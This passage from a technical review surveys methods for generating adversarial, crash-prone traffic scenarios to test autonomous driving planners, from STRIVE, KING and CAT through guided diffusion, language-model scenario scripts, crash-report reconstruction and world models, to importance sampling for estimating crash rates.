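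During training, Nie and colleagues rank every path that stays within the road layout above every path that doesn't, and weigh danger against realism only among the valid ones. They argue that a path through a building is invalid and that no amount of danger should compensate for this. Nearly 90% of the paths the model generated complied with the map. When they removed the map requirement, the model learned to take shortcuts off the road.

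### Optimising inside a traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which searches inside the traffic model itself. The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a smaller "latent" space and reconstructs it from there (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*). STRIVE uses 32 latent numbers to represent what one vehicle does over the next six seconds. A decoder turns them into changes in speed and in turning rate, and a bicycle model, a simple formula for how a steered vehicle moves, turns those changes into a path. A small change to the latent numbers usually produces another plausible manoeuvre, such as a slightly later lane change.

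The search has four steps:

1. Take an eight-second scene from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded traffic, keep the first two seconds and find latent numbers that reproduce the other six.
2. Decode the numbers into paths and run the planner against them.
3. Compute the cost, which combines the distance between the ego vehicle and the other vehicles with penalties for unlikely behaviour, leaving the road and hitting anyone else.
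4. Change every vehicle's latent numbers in the direction that lowers the cost, then return to step 2, for 200 rounds in all.

The distance term gives most weight to whichever vehicle and moment come closest to a collision. As the search proceeds, it concentrates on that vehicle, so nobody has to choose the adversary beforehand.

Step 4 requires an estimate of how the ego vehicle's path would change if the other vehicles moved differently, which a black-box planner doesn't provide. STRIVE therefore uses the traffic model's prediction of the ego vehicle's path as a stand-in and refits it to the path the planner drove. With a rule-based planner, the stand-in ended up about 1.2 metres from the true position. Processing a scene with ten vehicles took six to seven minutes. Rempe and colleagues also tried a simpler method without the stand-in, which estimated the changes in the ego vehicle's path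 by running the planner repeatedly and was about 40 times slower.

The prior constrains the adversary much less than it constrains the background traffic. The recordings contain no collisions, and Rempe and colleagues found that a large penalty for unlikely behaviour made collisions hard to produce. They reduced the penalty for vehicles close to hitting the ego vehicle, to as little as 1/200 of its value for the others.

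That exemption may have been larger than necessary. In a variant that no longer penalised departures from the original recording, Rempe and colleagues applied the same prior penalty to every vehicle. The share of scenes with a collision fell only from 34.6% to 30.5%, and the adversaries' behaviour became far more likely under the model.

The full version of STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4% of scenes with the rule-based planner, compared with 1.2% before the changes. It then searched for a way to avoid each collision by keeping the other vehicles close to their adversarial paths and optimising the ego vehicle's path. It succeeded in 87% of cases and discarded the rest. A failed search doesn't prove that a crash was unavoidable, but the filter separated easier scenes from harder ones. On average, 30% of the planner settings that Rempe and colleagues tried avoided the collision in scenes where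 the search had found a solution, compared with 12% in scenes where it hadn't.

Rempe and colleagues also used the scenes to improve the planner. Tuning it on ordinary and dangerous scenes together cut its collision rate in dangerous scenes from 69% to 51%, but raised the rate in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. When they gave the planner a second group of settings for dangerous moments, the rates were 4.6% in ordinary scenes and 54% in dangerous ones. Many of the remaining head-on and rear collisions happened because the planner could not change lanes. The researchers had built the planner with that limitation, so the result shows that STRIVE can expose a known fault, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

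### Following gradients through vehicle motion

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) uses no learned prior and relies on the bicycle model to keep the adversaries' motion physically possible. It adjusts their steering and acceleration at every time step. Its objective rewards closeness to the ego vehicle and penalises leaving the road or hitting another background car.

Four adversaries over 80 time steps have 640 such values, too many for trial and error. The bicycle model makes the search manageable because its equations can be used to calculate how each action affects every later position. For example, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration during the first second moves a car 2.5 metres further after three seconds, compared with half a metre if the acceleration comes during the third second. KING computes these effects for all the actions at once and changes each action in proportion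 to its influence on the cost.

An adversary's action also affects the distance indirectly, because the ego vehicle may see the other car coming and brake. Every KING simulation runs the real planner and so includes any braking, but the gradient calculation leaves it out. KING can therefore work with planners and camera simulators that can't supply gradients. When every component could supply gradients, Hanselmann and colleagues got worse results by including the indirect effect, because each step took longer and the total computing time was fixed. They expect the omission to matter more as planners get better at avoiding attacks.

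KING succeeded 20% more often than black-box search in the CARLA simulator. Its designers acknowledge that some of its scenarios are unlikely in daily traffic, a consequence of having no prior. Rempe and colleagues measured this effect with their own method, which resembles KING and optimises one car's accelerations through a bicycle model. In 139 scenes where both this method and STRIVE caused a collision with a replayed ego vehicle, its car accelerated or braked about twice as hard as STRIVE's adversary (2.0 against 1.0 m/s²). It also left the road more often (16.5% of scenes against 10.8%), and the solution search less often found a way to avoid the collision (73% against 84%).

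### Choosing among predicted paths

Zhang and Li (2023), in *CAT*, avoid optimising a path at all. An ordinary motion-prediction model already proposes many paths that a car might take, each with a probability, so their method re-ranks those proposals. It breaks the problem into factors:

P(path | collision) ∝ P(path) × P(ego response | path) × P(collision | path, ego response)

The ego vehicle's recent runs can be used to estimate its likely responses. Suppose the prediction model gives an early cut-in a probability of 25% and a late one 5%, and the early cut-in would have hit the ego vehicle in one of its last five runs and the late one in four. The scores are 0.25 × 1/5 = 0.05 and 0.05 × 4/5 = 0.04, so the method selects the early cut-in. Once the planner has learned to brake for early cut-ins, their score drops to zero and the method selects the late one instead. Zhang and Li train the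 planner continuously in this way, using new scenarios that target its current weaknesses.

Because of the multiplication, a path that never reaches the ego vehicle scores zero, however likely it is. So if only one of the proposed paths leads to a collision, CAT selects it even when the prediction model assigns it a probability near zero. This probably explains why the CAT adversary in Stoler and colleagues' comparison stopped and turned straight into the ego vehicle.

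That comparison also found that training against CAT was worse than training without an adversary. Nie and colleagues' results are more favourable. In scenarios generated by CAT, their CAT-trained planner crashed in 30% of runs, compared with 45% for a planner trained on unmodified recordings. In scenarios from a rule-based generator, the figures were 39% and 46%. But in SAGE's scenarios, the CAT-trained planner drove about a fifth more slowly than the one trained on recordings and completed less of its route. Some of its advantage may therefore come from general caution, which an operator could get more easily by lowering the speed limit.

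### Adding danger while removing noise

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, learn to turn noise into data. During training, a program adds random noise to recorded paths and a network learns to recover the originals. To generate traffic, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the network's estimate of the finished paths at each step. Without guidance, the result resembles ordinary driving. Guided diffusion adds a small push towards danger during these steps, so one trained model can produce many kinds of conflict.

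Safe-Sim (2024) and DiffScene (2025) are well-known generators of this type. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Sim as a closed-loop method that focuses on intersections and uses proposed paths to steer its adversary. *KG-ASG* groups DiffScene with methods that use guidance to create dangerous scenes while keeping the paths plausible.

Pal and colleagues write the distribution that guidance aims for as:

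p(x) ∝ q(x) e^(−βE(x))

Here q is the distribution of ordinary traffic learned by the trained model, and E is an energy that is low for dangerous encounters. The most likely x under p minimises E(x) − (1/β) log q(x), which is the objective from the start of the section with w = 1/β. STRIVE and KING search for a single encounter with a low objective value, whereas a diffusion model draws samples and can return a different encounter each time.

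Suppose cut-in gaps in ordinary traffic follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5, and the energy E = (x − 8)²/2 favours gaps near 8 metres. With β at 0.04, the guided distribution has a mean of 14 metres and a standard deviation of 3.5. With β at 0.36, the mean falls to 9.2 metres and the standard deviation to 1.6. Stronger guidance therefore makes the cut-ins more dangerous and more alike.

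The program can't compute the exact push for a half-finished, noisy plan, so it uses an approximation. Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, give a version that is easy to follow. With E as the cost, their update is:

ŷ ← ŷ − η ∇E(f(X, decode(ŷ)))

At each denoising step, the network estimates the finished plan ŷ from the noisy one. The decoder converts ŷ into accelerations and turning rates, and the motion model f computes everyone's path from their current state X. The gradient ∇E is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the energy and makes the encounter more dangerous. In the cut-in example, a plan with a 20-metre gap has a gradient of 12. With a step size η of 0.1, subtracting 0.1 times the gradient shortens the gap to 18.8 metres. At the next, less noisy step,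 the network again pulls the plan towards ordinary traffic.

The early denoising steps are a poor time to apply guidance because the network's estimate is still very rough. Pal and colleagues apply it near the end, and they doubled the number of denoising steps from 10 to 20 to allow more guided steps there.

### Making guided diffusion fast enough to react

A diffusion-based adversary that reacts to the ego vehicle must replan several times a second, and each plan takes many denoising steps. In 2025, Nie and colleagues considered diffusion too computationally intensive for generating scenarios during closed-loop training.

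Phoolari and colleagues weakened that objection in June 2026 by starting denoising closer to the final result, so that five steps are enough. A conventional prediction model first proposes six futures for each road user. The program compresses each future into 32 numbers and starts denoising from noise centred on their average. A plan took 91 milliseconds without guidance and 129 with it, compared with 526 for guided planning with 25 steps. At ten guided plans per simulated second, eight seconds of traffic would take about ten seconds to generate. Background vehicles collided and left the road slightly more often with 25 steps than with five.

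For attacks, the same study treats the encounter as a game of pursuit. The program alternates between changing the adversary's plan to endanger the ego vehicle and changing the ego vehicle's predicted plan to escape. The adversary therefore prepares for an opponent that tries to get away. Phoolari and colleagues tested three levels of pursuit in 100 scenarios, with three repeats:

| Pursuit weight | Adversary hits the ego vehicle | Adversary leaves the road | Impact speed | Distance from recorded motion (lower is better) |
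|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.9% | 2.8% | 4.2 m/s | 0.53 |
| 30 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 6.1 m/s | 0.58 |
| 60 | 47.8% | 5.8% | 7.8 m/s | 0.66 |

Collisions rose two and a half times, but the adversary left the road twice as often and its motion looked less like recorded driving. The step size rose along with the pursuit weight, so the table doesn't show which of them contributed more to these two problems.

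### One model as planner and adversary

In September 2026, Pal and colleagues used one type of diffusion model to control both the ego vehicle and a chosen adversary. They trained it on nuPlan, a planning benchmark with 1,500 hours of recorded driving. One decoder plans for the ego vehicle, and another, sampled separately, drives the adversary under guidance. The other vehicles follow a standard car-following model.

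The energy function determines the type of conflict. For a cut-in, it is the average squared distance between the adversary and the centre of the ego vehicle's lane, so lowering it moves the adversary into that lane. For braking, it penalises any progress beyond what a gradually falling target speed would allow. The tester can also chain these functions, for example by making a distant lead car brake until the gap closes and then cut in. Pal and colleagues had to modify a third energy, based on TTC, because the adversary tended to steer towards the ego vehicle's current position, which caused abrupt and sometimes unavoidable crashes. They made it steer towards where the ego vehicle would be a little later.

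They tested two planners on the combined cut-in and braking attack, the existing Diffusion Planner and their own version, in which scene information interacts with the planned paths earlier in the network.

| | Diffusion Planner | New version |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan score without an adversary | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| nuPlan score with an adversary | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| Collisions caused by the ego vehicle, without an adversary | 4% | 4% |
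| Collisions caused by the ego vehicle, with an adversary | 23% | 26% |

The planner with the better ordinary score did worse under attack. This reversal is a useful warning about benchmark rankings, but it rests on 25 scenes that Pal and colleagues picked by hand, and they acknowledge possible selection bias. The collision rates differ by less than one scene, so the evidence for the reversal is mainly the nuPlan score. A more important finding for engineers is that in the cut-in and braking scenarios the study examined, both planners only braked and neither tried to steer around the adversary. Braking was not enough at intersections, where a car was about to cross their path.

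Using related models for the planners and the adversary saves effort, but it could hide some failures. Both learned from the same recordings, so the adversary is unlikely to produce manoeuvres that were missing from the planners' training data.

### Giving several cars different roles

When several cars attack at once, two of them may hit the ego vehicle together, leaving the engineer unsure what went wrong. *KG-ASG*, from May 2026, allows only one car, the primary adversary, to cause the collision. Up to two supporting cars restrict the ego vehicle's options without touching it. In a cut-in, the primary adversary might enter the ego vehicle's lane while one supporting car blocks the lane alongside and another follows closely behind.

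A small language model, fine-tuned on 1,500 examples of structured collision knowledge, chooses the type of collision and assigns the roles. As in CAT, a separate prediction model proposes 32 paths for each car, and the generator ranks them by how well they fit the assigned role. Filters then reject paths that break traffic rules or physical limits, and any scenario in which a supporting car hits the ego vehicle. None of these filters checks whether the ego vehicle could avoid the collision.

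The full method caused collisions in 92.6% of scenes with a replayed ego vehicle, and no scene involved more than one colliding car. A version with the same number of cars but no language model caused collisions in 93.0% of scenes and multiple collisions in 43.6%. The filters probably contributed more to this difference than the collision knowledge did. With the trained language model and role-based ranking but without the final filters, only 68.8% of scenes ended in a valid collision with the primary adversary alone. Adding the filters raised this to 92.2%.

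With all constraints on, 13% of scenarios still exceeded the acceleration limit and 19% exceeded the sideways acceleration limit, even though the physical filter was described as a hard limit.

When the ego vehicle avoids a collision, the program revises the attack based on the path the vehicle drove, up to five times. If the vehicle escaped by braking early, for instance, the next attempt delays the conflict to leave less room for braking. Against three controllers, the first attempt caused a collision in 39% to 47% of scenes, and the retries raised this to between 52% and 55%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of having more attempts.

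### Cost, control and reaction

The mechanisms differ most in how much the tester can specify and when the adversary takes account of the ego vehicle:

| Method | Computing cost | Control over the type of conflict | Reaction to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 6 to 7 minutes for ten vehicles | Little, though testers can group the results afterwards | Adjusts to the planner during the search, then follows a fixed path |
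| KING | Less than black-box search | Little | Adjusts to the planner during the search, then follows fixed actions |
| CAT | Low, because it only re-ranks predicted paths | Limited to the paths the prediction model proposes | Uses the ego vehicle's recent runs, then follows a fixed path |
| *KG-ASG* | 5.5 seconds, or 10.9 with retries | Chooses the collision type and the car that collides | Revises the path between runs |
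| Phoolari and colleagues | 0.13 seconds per guided plan | Set by the cost function | Makes a new plan ten times a second |

The times were measured on different computers, including a single 2018 graphics card for STRIVE and a server with eight much newer ones for *KG-ASG*, so only the large differences are informative.

Adversaries that follow a path fixed in advance cause far fewer collisions once the ego vehicle can respond. In Nie and colleagues' tests, CAT's collision rate fell from 95% with a replayed ego vehicle to 30% with the learned planner, and KING's fell from 41% to 19%. The rate for *KG-ASG* fell from 93% to 39% in a similar comparison. More than half of each generator's apparent success depended on an ego vehicle that would not brake.

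Re-ranking predicted paths is still the obvious choice for training a planner, which needs thousands of new scenarios. Guided diffusion suits a tester who wants a specific manoeuvre from an adversary that adapts during the run. STRIVE is slower and harder to direct, but it can produce conflicts that nobody specified. In some of its scenes, a braking car ahead made the ego vehicle brake, and a third car then hit the ego vehicle from behind. Rempe and colleagues added a penalty to suppress these rear-end collisions, which they considered mostly the following driver's fault.

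### The last seconds before a crash

Testers most need the learned priors to model what drivers do before a crash, but all of these models learn that almost entirely from drivers who didn't crash. The 1,500 hours in nuPlan would cover 37,500 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. At one police-recorded crash per 480,000 miles, the American rate that Chen and colleagues calculated, that distance would include about 0.08 crashes. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset is smaller, at just over 500 hours, and nuScenes contains no collisions.

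A model can still assign a probability to behaviour absent from its training data, but that probability depends mostly on the model's mathematical form. For example, suppose two models of ordinary braking and acceleration both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², but one uses a normal distribution and the other a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Both put about 95% of behaviour within 2 m/s² of zero, so a modest set of recordings would hardly distinguish them. Yet the chance of braking harder than 8 m/s² is about 6 in a million under the Laplace model and 10 billion times smaller under the normal one. A generator that penalises unlikely behaviour would therefore treat an emergency stop as unusual under the Laplace model but practically impossible under the normal one.

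The model also learns from the recordings that drivers resolve conflicts. A driver who approaches a queue too fast nearly always brakes in time, so the model predicts braking after a fast approach. The prior therefore assigns a very low probability to a driver who is looking at a phone and fails to brake, even though inattention is a familiar cause of crashes. As a result, the penalty may steer a search away from a realistic crash and towards a stranger one in which each movement looks normal on its own.

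STRIVE relaxes the penalty near the collision, which allows the crash to happen, but the adversary's final movements then come mainly from the search objective and the bicycle model. Pal and colleagues report that their adversary's speed, acceleration and jerk stayed fairly close to normal driving. This shows that a car could move that way, but not that a driver in that situation would. The problem extends beyond these methods. In a review of 91 studies of generative AI for testing, Song and colleagues list poor generalisation to under-represented data among the common limitations.

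*KG-ASG* partly compensates by taking its collision types from a US classification of pre-crash situations, which helps determine which cars should come into conflict and where. A general motion-prediction model still generates the paths, so the movements in the last second are extrapolated from drivers who did not crash.

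## Scenarios from language models, crash records and generated video

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few crashes, so some researchers take scenarios from other sources. Traffic laws and crash classifications describe dangerous encounters, and a language model can turn these descriptions into code. Crash reports and surveillance videos document real collisions. Video models trained on large collections of footage can generate scenes that no test vehicle has encountered.

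There are many studies in this area, but they are hard to compare. Song and colleagues counted more than 160 metrics in the studies they reviewed, and relatively few of those studies used a simulator. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) cites 93 works on generating scenarios with large pre-trained models. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies and ten earlier surveys, selected from about 1,300 search results. It found that researchers consistently named validation as a major challenge, because the field has no standard measures of a scenario's quality.

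### From a sentence to a simulation

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a scenario generator called ScenGE, described in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, which the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published in March 2026. ScenGE starts from a short description of harmless traffic, such as a car driving across a junction. It looks up relevant entries in a library of 27 traffic regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 types of pre-crash situation. A language model then invents one adversary that breaks a rule in a plausible way, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. The model specifies what the adversary is, where it starts, what it does, the type of road and the state of the traffic lights. ScenGE puts these details into a template written in Scenic, a programming language for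 traffic scenes, and the CARLA simulator runs the result.

The next stage changes the surrounding traffic. CARLA adds ten cars that drive normally, and ScenGE records their paths. It selects the four cars whose movements matter most to the ego vehicle and the adversary, and bends part of each path to lower a cost:

cost = 0.3 × distance from the ego vehicle + 0.2 × distance from the line of sight + 0.5 × roughness of the path

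The first term moves cars towards the ego vehicle, which leaves it less room to swerve. The second term moves a car into the line of sight between the ego vehicle and the adversary, hiding the pedestrian. The third discourages abrupt movements. The four cars then follow these fixed paths while the ego vehicle drives.

ScenGE's runs against three planners trained by reinforcement learning ended in a collision 82.0% of the time. The study reports this as 31.96% more "severe collision cases" than earlier methods, but the figure doesn't measure severity. It is the difference in percentage points between ScenGE's collision rate and the 50.0% average of five earlier generators. ChatScene, the best of the five, also uses a language model and reached 75.1%, only 6.9 points below ScenGE.

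The high collision rate is probably due as much to the planners as to the scenarios. LMDrive, a driving system built on a large vision-language model, scored 87.7 on routes without other traffic, 83.7 with the adversary alone and 80.4 with the altered background cars as well. The difference between the last two scores is smaller than the reported margins of about 5 points. An ego vehicle trained on ScenGE's scenarios collided in only 3.1% of runs on unseen routes. If those runs were as dangerous as the original ones, a better planner could have avoided most of the original collisions.

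ScenGE took an average of 0.024 GPU hours per scenario, or about a minute and a half on one graphics card, compared with four to ten minutes for three older methods. That average comes from batches in which each script produced 20 variations, so a single new scenario would probably take longer.

Liu and colleagues also showed 40 videos of their scenarios to 30 licensed drivers, who rated them on a five-point scale. The ratings averaged 4.77 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. The study describes no comparison with real crashes or other generators' scenarios, so these high ratings don't show that ScenGE is more realistic than other generators.

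A test on a closed road is more persuasive, because it shows that at least one real automated vehicle handles two of the scenarios badly. Liu and colleagues recreated each scenario 15 times with the vehicle, whose identity they kept confidential, and limited the speed for safety. The vehicle reacted too late to the hidden pedestrian in 11 runs. In nine runs of the other scenario, it failed to change course for a scooter that accelerated towards it during a left turn.

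*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a trained adversary. The language model turns a description into a structured summary with separate parts for the road, the starting positions and the behaviour. The program checks this summary against the description, generates several versions and keeps the one that agrees best with the others. A converter then turns that version into Python code. Reinforcement learning trains an adversary in the scene and then trains the ego vehicle against it. The adversaries caused collisions in 70.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for an earlier method in the same simulator. Training the ego vehicle reduced the rate to 39.9%.

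On six test descriptions, the summaries scored 80 for quality, compared with 71 when Zhang and colleagues removed the step that compares versions. But one of the scoring criteria measures how central a version is in that comparison, so part of the advantage is built into the test.

### When the code fails

Some generated scripts don't run, which is why Gao and colleagues list compile errors and successful executions among the field's usual measures. ScenGE's template prevents many such errors but limits the language model to scenarios that fit the template. PCASim gives the language model more freedom, and Zhang and colleagues report conversion errors from mismatched map formats and inconsistent output from commercial language models. It is unclear how common these errors are, because the study gives 30% as both the increase in scenes that run and the reduction in collisions.

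A script can also run without errors but fail to produce the intended encounter. Suppose the description asks for a cyclist to cross in front of the ego vehicle. The script starts the cyclist 12 metres from the ego vehicle's path at 3 metres per second, when the ego vehicle is 30 metres from the crossing point and travelling at 10 metres per second. The ego vehicle reaches the crossing point after 3 seconds and the cyclist after 4, so the cyclist crosses behind it. The ADS then passes the test without having to respond to the cyclist. A generator can detect this by measuring the encounter with one of the criticality metrics, and then adjust the timing.

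*End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds that language-model scripts usually need extensive prompt work and can't guarantee varied behaviour or respect for traffic rules. Language models therefore seem most useful for proposing the type of encounter, while a search or a trained adversary works out the details.

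### Rebuilding crashes from written reports

In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rebuild real crashes. They began with 387 reports that companies testing automated vehicles had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Excluding rear-end collisions left 180, and merging similar cases and dropping simple ones left 33.

For each report, the language model identifies the road users, their positions relative to the ego vehicle and the order of their actions. The program chooses a suitable road from the simulator's map and writes the scenario in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format that many simulators can read. The model identified the number and type of other road users correctly about 97% of the time. Its accuracy was lower for sequences of actions (90%) and positions (88%), because the reports vary in style and sometimes leave out important details.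 Ji and colleagues corrected the mistakes by hand. All 33 scenarios then ran, and 31 matched their reports. In the other two, road users moved at the wrong time.

A vague report leaves gaps even when it is read correctly. When a report gave no speed, the program assumed 6 metres per second for a car and 3 for a bicycle, and it started every scenario in sunny weather. The resulting scenario preserves the order of events but may lose what made the encounter dangerous.

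Ji and colleagues varied speeds, paths, weather, vehicle types and obstacles to produce 4,373 scenario files. They added one element at a time, so an engineer can compare two files that differ in a single element and see which addition caused a failure. They ran 1,832 of the files on Autoware and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Almost two thirds were uncomfortable movements such as sharp turns, and 179 were collisions. Scenarios with two other road users led to collisions roughly three times as often as those with one.

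The failures revealed specific faults in the software. When Autoware started in the opposite lane, two of its modules used different identifiers for the same route and waited indefinitely for them to match. On wet roads, it sometimes combined heavy throttle with a large steering angle, so the front wheels slipped and the car did not move. Neither fault is closely related to the reported crashes, which served mainly as starting points for a search.

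Crash reports are also a biased sample of dangerous encounters. The testing companies write the California reports themselves, and the reports cover collisions but not the near misses that an ADS handled well. Ji and colleagues added another bias by leaving out rear-end collisions, which made up more than half of the reports. Rear-end collisions are far more common among Waymo's injury crashes than collisions at intersections. Crash reports can help testers choose what to test, but counting them doesn't show how often each type of encounter happens.

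### Adversaries that resemble real crashes

Surveillance video shows how each vehicle moved in the seconds before impact, which written reports describe only roughly. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 1,000 crash videos to make the adversaries in CAT and SEAL more realistic. They estimated the road users' paths with standard vision software and discarded unclear footage, unavoidable collisions and clips that showed too little of the lead-up. This left 144 crashes involving 385 road users. The selection probably under-represents crashes in darkness or heavy rain, when footage is less clear.

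Stoler and colleagues then trained a neural network to represent each road user's behaviour as 16 numbers, with similar behaviours given similar numbers. Most of the training data came from ordinary traffic. For each driver, the researchers computed one danger score for what the driver did and another for what would have happened if the driver had carried on as before. They counted behaviour as safe if it lowered the danger, such as braking for a queue, and unsafe if it raised the danger, such as pulling out in front of another car. They then refined the network using the crash videos, which they had labelled by hand.

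To choose an attack, RCG takes 32 paths from a prediction model, as CAT and SEAL do. It keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's recent paths and picks the one that most resembles known unsafe behaviour. The crash videos can therefore influence which of the model's paths RCG picks, but they can't add new ones.

Stoler and colleagues trained planners against each generator and tested them in seven settings, two with unmodified recordings and five with adversaries. The first two columns of figures describe the scenarios, and the other three describe the planner that trained on them:

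| Generator used for training | Runs that ego vehicles completed in its scenarios | Difference from recorded acceleration (lower is better) | Trained planner's success | Trained planner's crashes | Trained planner left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE | 42.1% | 0.617 | 31.2% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 0.281 | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
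| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 0.117 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

The original versions of CAT and SEAL produced the hardest scenarios, but planners trained on the milder RCG versions did better. However, GOOSE's scenarios were the easiest and produced the worst planner. Across the five generators, the planner's success follows the realism of the adversary's acceleration more closely than the difficulty of the scenarios, although five cases are too few to establish a rule.

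Stoler and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.2%, or three to four percentage points, mostly because planners left the road less often. Their crash rates hardly changed. On 100 difficult recorded scenes, planners trained with SEAL succeeded 36.5% of the time with or without RCG. Results varied a lot between training runs, though the RCG versions did at least as well as the originals in all seven settings. Real crash data seem to have made the adversaries more useful for training, but the experiment gives little evidence that training against them helped planners avoid crashes.

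### Generating camera and lidar data

The generators described so far control where road users go. That is enough to test a separate planner, but an end-to-end ADS uses one network to turn camera images and other sensor data directly into driving. A closed-loop test of such a system needs new sensor data at every step, showing the scene as it would look after the ego vehicle's last action. For many vehicles, this includes data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

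Such data can come from a 3D reconstruction of a recorded drive. According to Waymo, the images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded the view from there. A world model avoids this problem by generating the scene with a neural network that predicts how the surroundings will change in response to the vehicle's actions.

The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that learned from an extremely large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce matching camera and lidar data for its own sensors. Engineers can control it in three ways:

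- Driving actions show what would have happened if the car had behaved differently, for example by carrying on instead of yielding.
- A scene layout sets the road, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- Written prompts change the weather or time of day, or create a whole scene, such as a flooded street or an elephant in the road.

The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. In principle, the layout control could take an adversary's path from one of the earlier generators, and the world model would then produce the sensor data.

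Waymo's announcement contains many demonstrations but no measurements. It doesn't report how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, how accurately the scene responds to braking and steering, or whether failures in the model predict failures on the road. Such measurements would be difficult for the rarest scenes, like tornadoes, because few if any real lidar recordings exist for comparison.

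Other groups have built similar systems. GAIA-2, from the British company Wayve, generates video from several cameras at once and lets the user specify the ego vehicle's motion and the other road users. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), from November, presents a model trained with rewards for video that a vision-language model judges physically plausible. Fifteen experts in automated driving compared it with four other world models and rated its physics significantly higher than the strongest competitor's. This is encouraging, but the model's designers ran the comparison, and the experts could judge only how the physics looked. A car braking from 20 metres per second stops in 25 metres if it decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, and in 33 metres at 6. Either stop may look normal on video, but the difference can determine whether a following car hits the braking one.

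### When the generated physics is wrong

Gao and colleagues found that world models struggle with vehicle dynamics, tyre grip and collision forces, and that objects sometimes appear or disappear suddenly. Their criticism covers Genie 3 but predates Waymo's announcement of its adapted version. Such errors can make a test too harsh or too lenient. If a car suddenly appears 5 metres ahead, the ADS may have a crash it could not have avoided. If an oncoming car vanishes just before impact, a dangerous manoeuvre passes the test. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), an August review of 200 papers on world models, also warns that a model can score well when it generates a fixed video but drift badly when it has to respond to a vehicle's actions.

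In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested this with two driving world models built by other groups, Vista and Epona. The model with better visual quality was worse at following the ego vehicle's actions. Two models are too few to show that the two qualities usually conflict, but the result shows that realistic video doesn't guarantee a realistic response.

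They trace the problem to the training data. A world model learns the effects of actions from recorded driving, so it has plenty of examples of gentle braking and very few of a hard swerve at motorway speed. An ADS in a dangerous test is likely to take just such an unusual action, and the model then has to guess the result. Oefinger and colleagues propose that developers should pass five levels in order before anyone accepts a world model's results as evidence of safety:

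| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated video is realistic and stable |
| 1 | Different actions by the ego vehicle lead to correspondingly different outcomes |
| 2 | The responses are valid within stated conditions and a stated length of simulation, and the model detects and refuses anything outside them |
| 3 | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from those of the ADS |
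| 4 | Results in the simulator predict results in the real world |

The experiments covered levels 0 and 1 and one part of level 2, the length of simulation. There is no general method yet for detecting when a world model is being used outside the conditions where it is valid, and level 3 requires real failure data, which are scarce.

Li and colleagues avoid some of these problems by generating only the throttle, steering and braking of selected background vehicles. CARLA calculates the resulting motion and renders the camera images. These images are less realistic than the best generated video, but a car can't vanish just before a collision.

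## Estimating crash rates from deliberately dangerous tests

Autoware.Universe failed 224 of the 723 cases in the Driver Licensing Test, or 31%. Like the share of crashes in a search, this figure depends on the choice of cases and isn't a crash rate. It would have been lower if Liu and colleagues had included the easy cases, in which the ego vehicle hardly has to react.

Importance sampling estimates a crash rate from dangerous tests by correcting for how much more often each danger occurred in the tests than in ordinary traffic.

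### Weighting each test

Let P(x) be the naturalistic distribution, which gives the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic, and let P(A | x) be the chance that the ego vehicle crashes in that scenario. The overall crash probability is:

P(A) = Σ P(A | x) P(x)

The tester draws scenarios from a more dangerous distribution, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

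P(A) = Σ P(A | x) [P(x) / q(x)] q(x)

The sum is now an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each result has the weight W(x) = P(x)/q(x). With n tests, the estimate is:

P(A) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) W(xᵢ)

The indicator I is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If a manoeuvre is 1,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as q gives some probability to every scenario that can occur in traffic and end in a crash. Unlike extreme value theory, which extrapolates from near misses, this method counts simulated crashes.

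Suppose a reckless cut-in happens in one in 100,000 test drives and causes a crash one time in ten, and nothing else causes crashes. The crash probability p is then one in a million. With plain sampling, the relative standard error after n tests is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 million tests.

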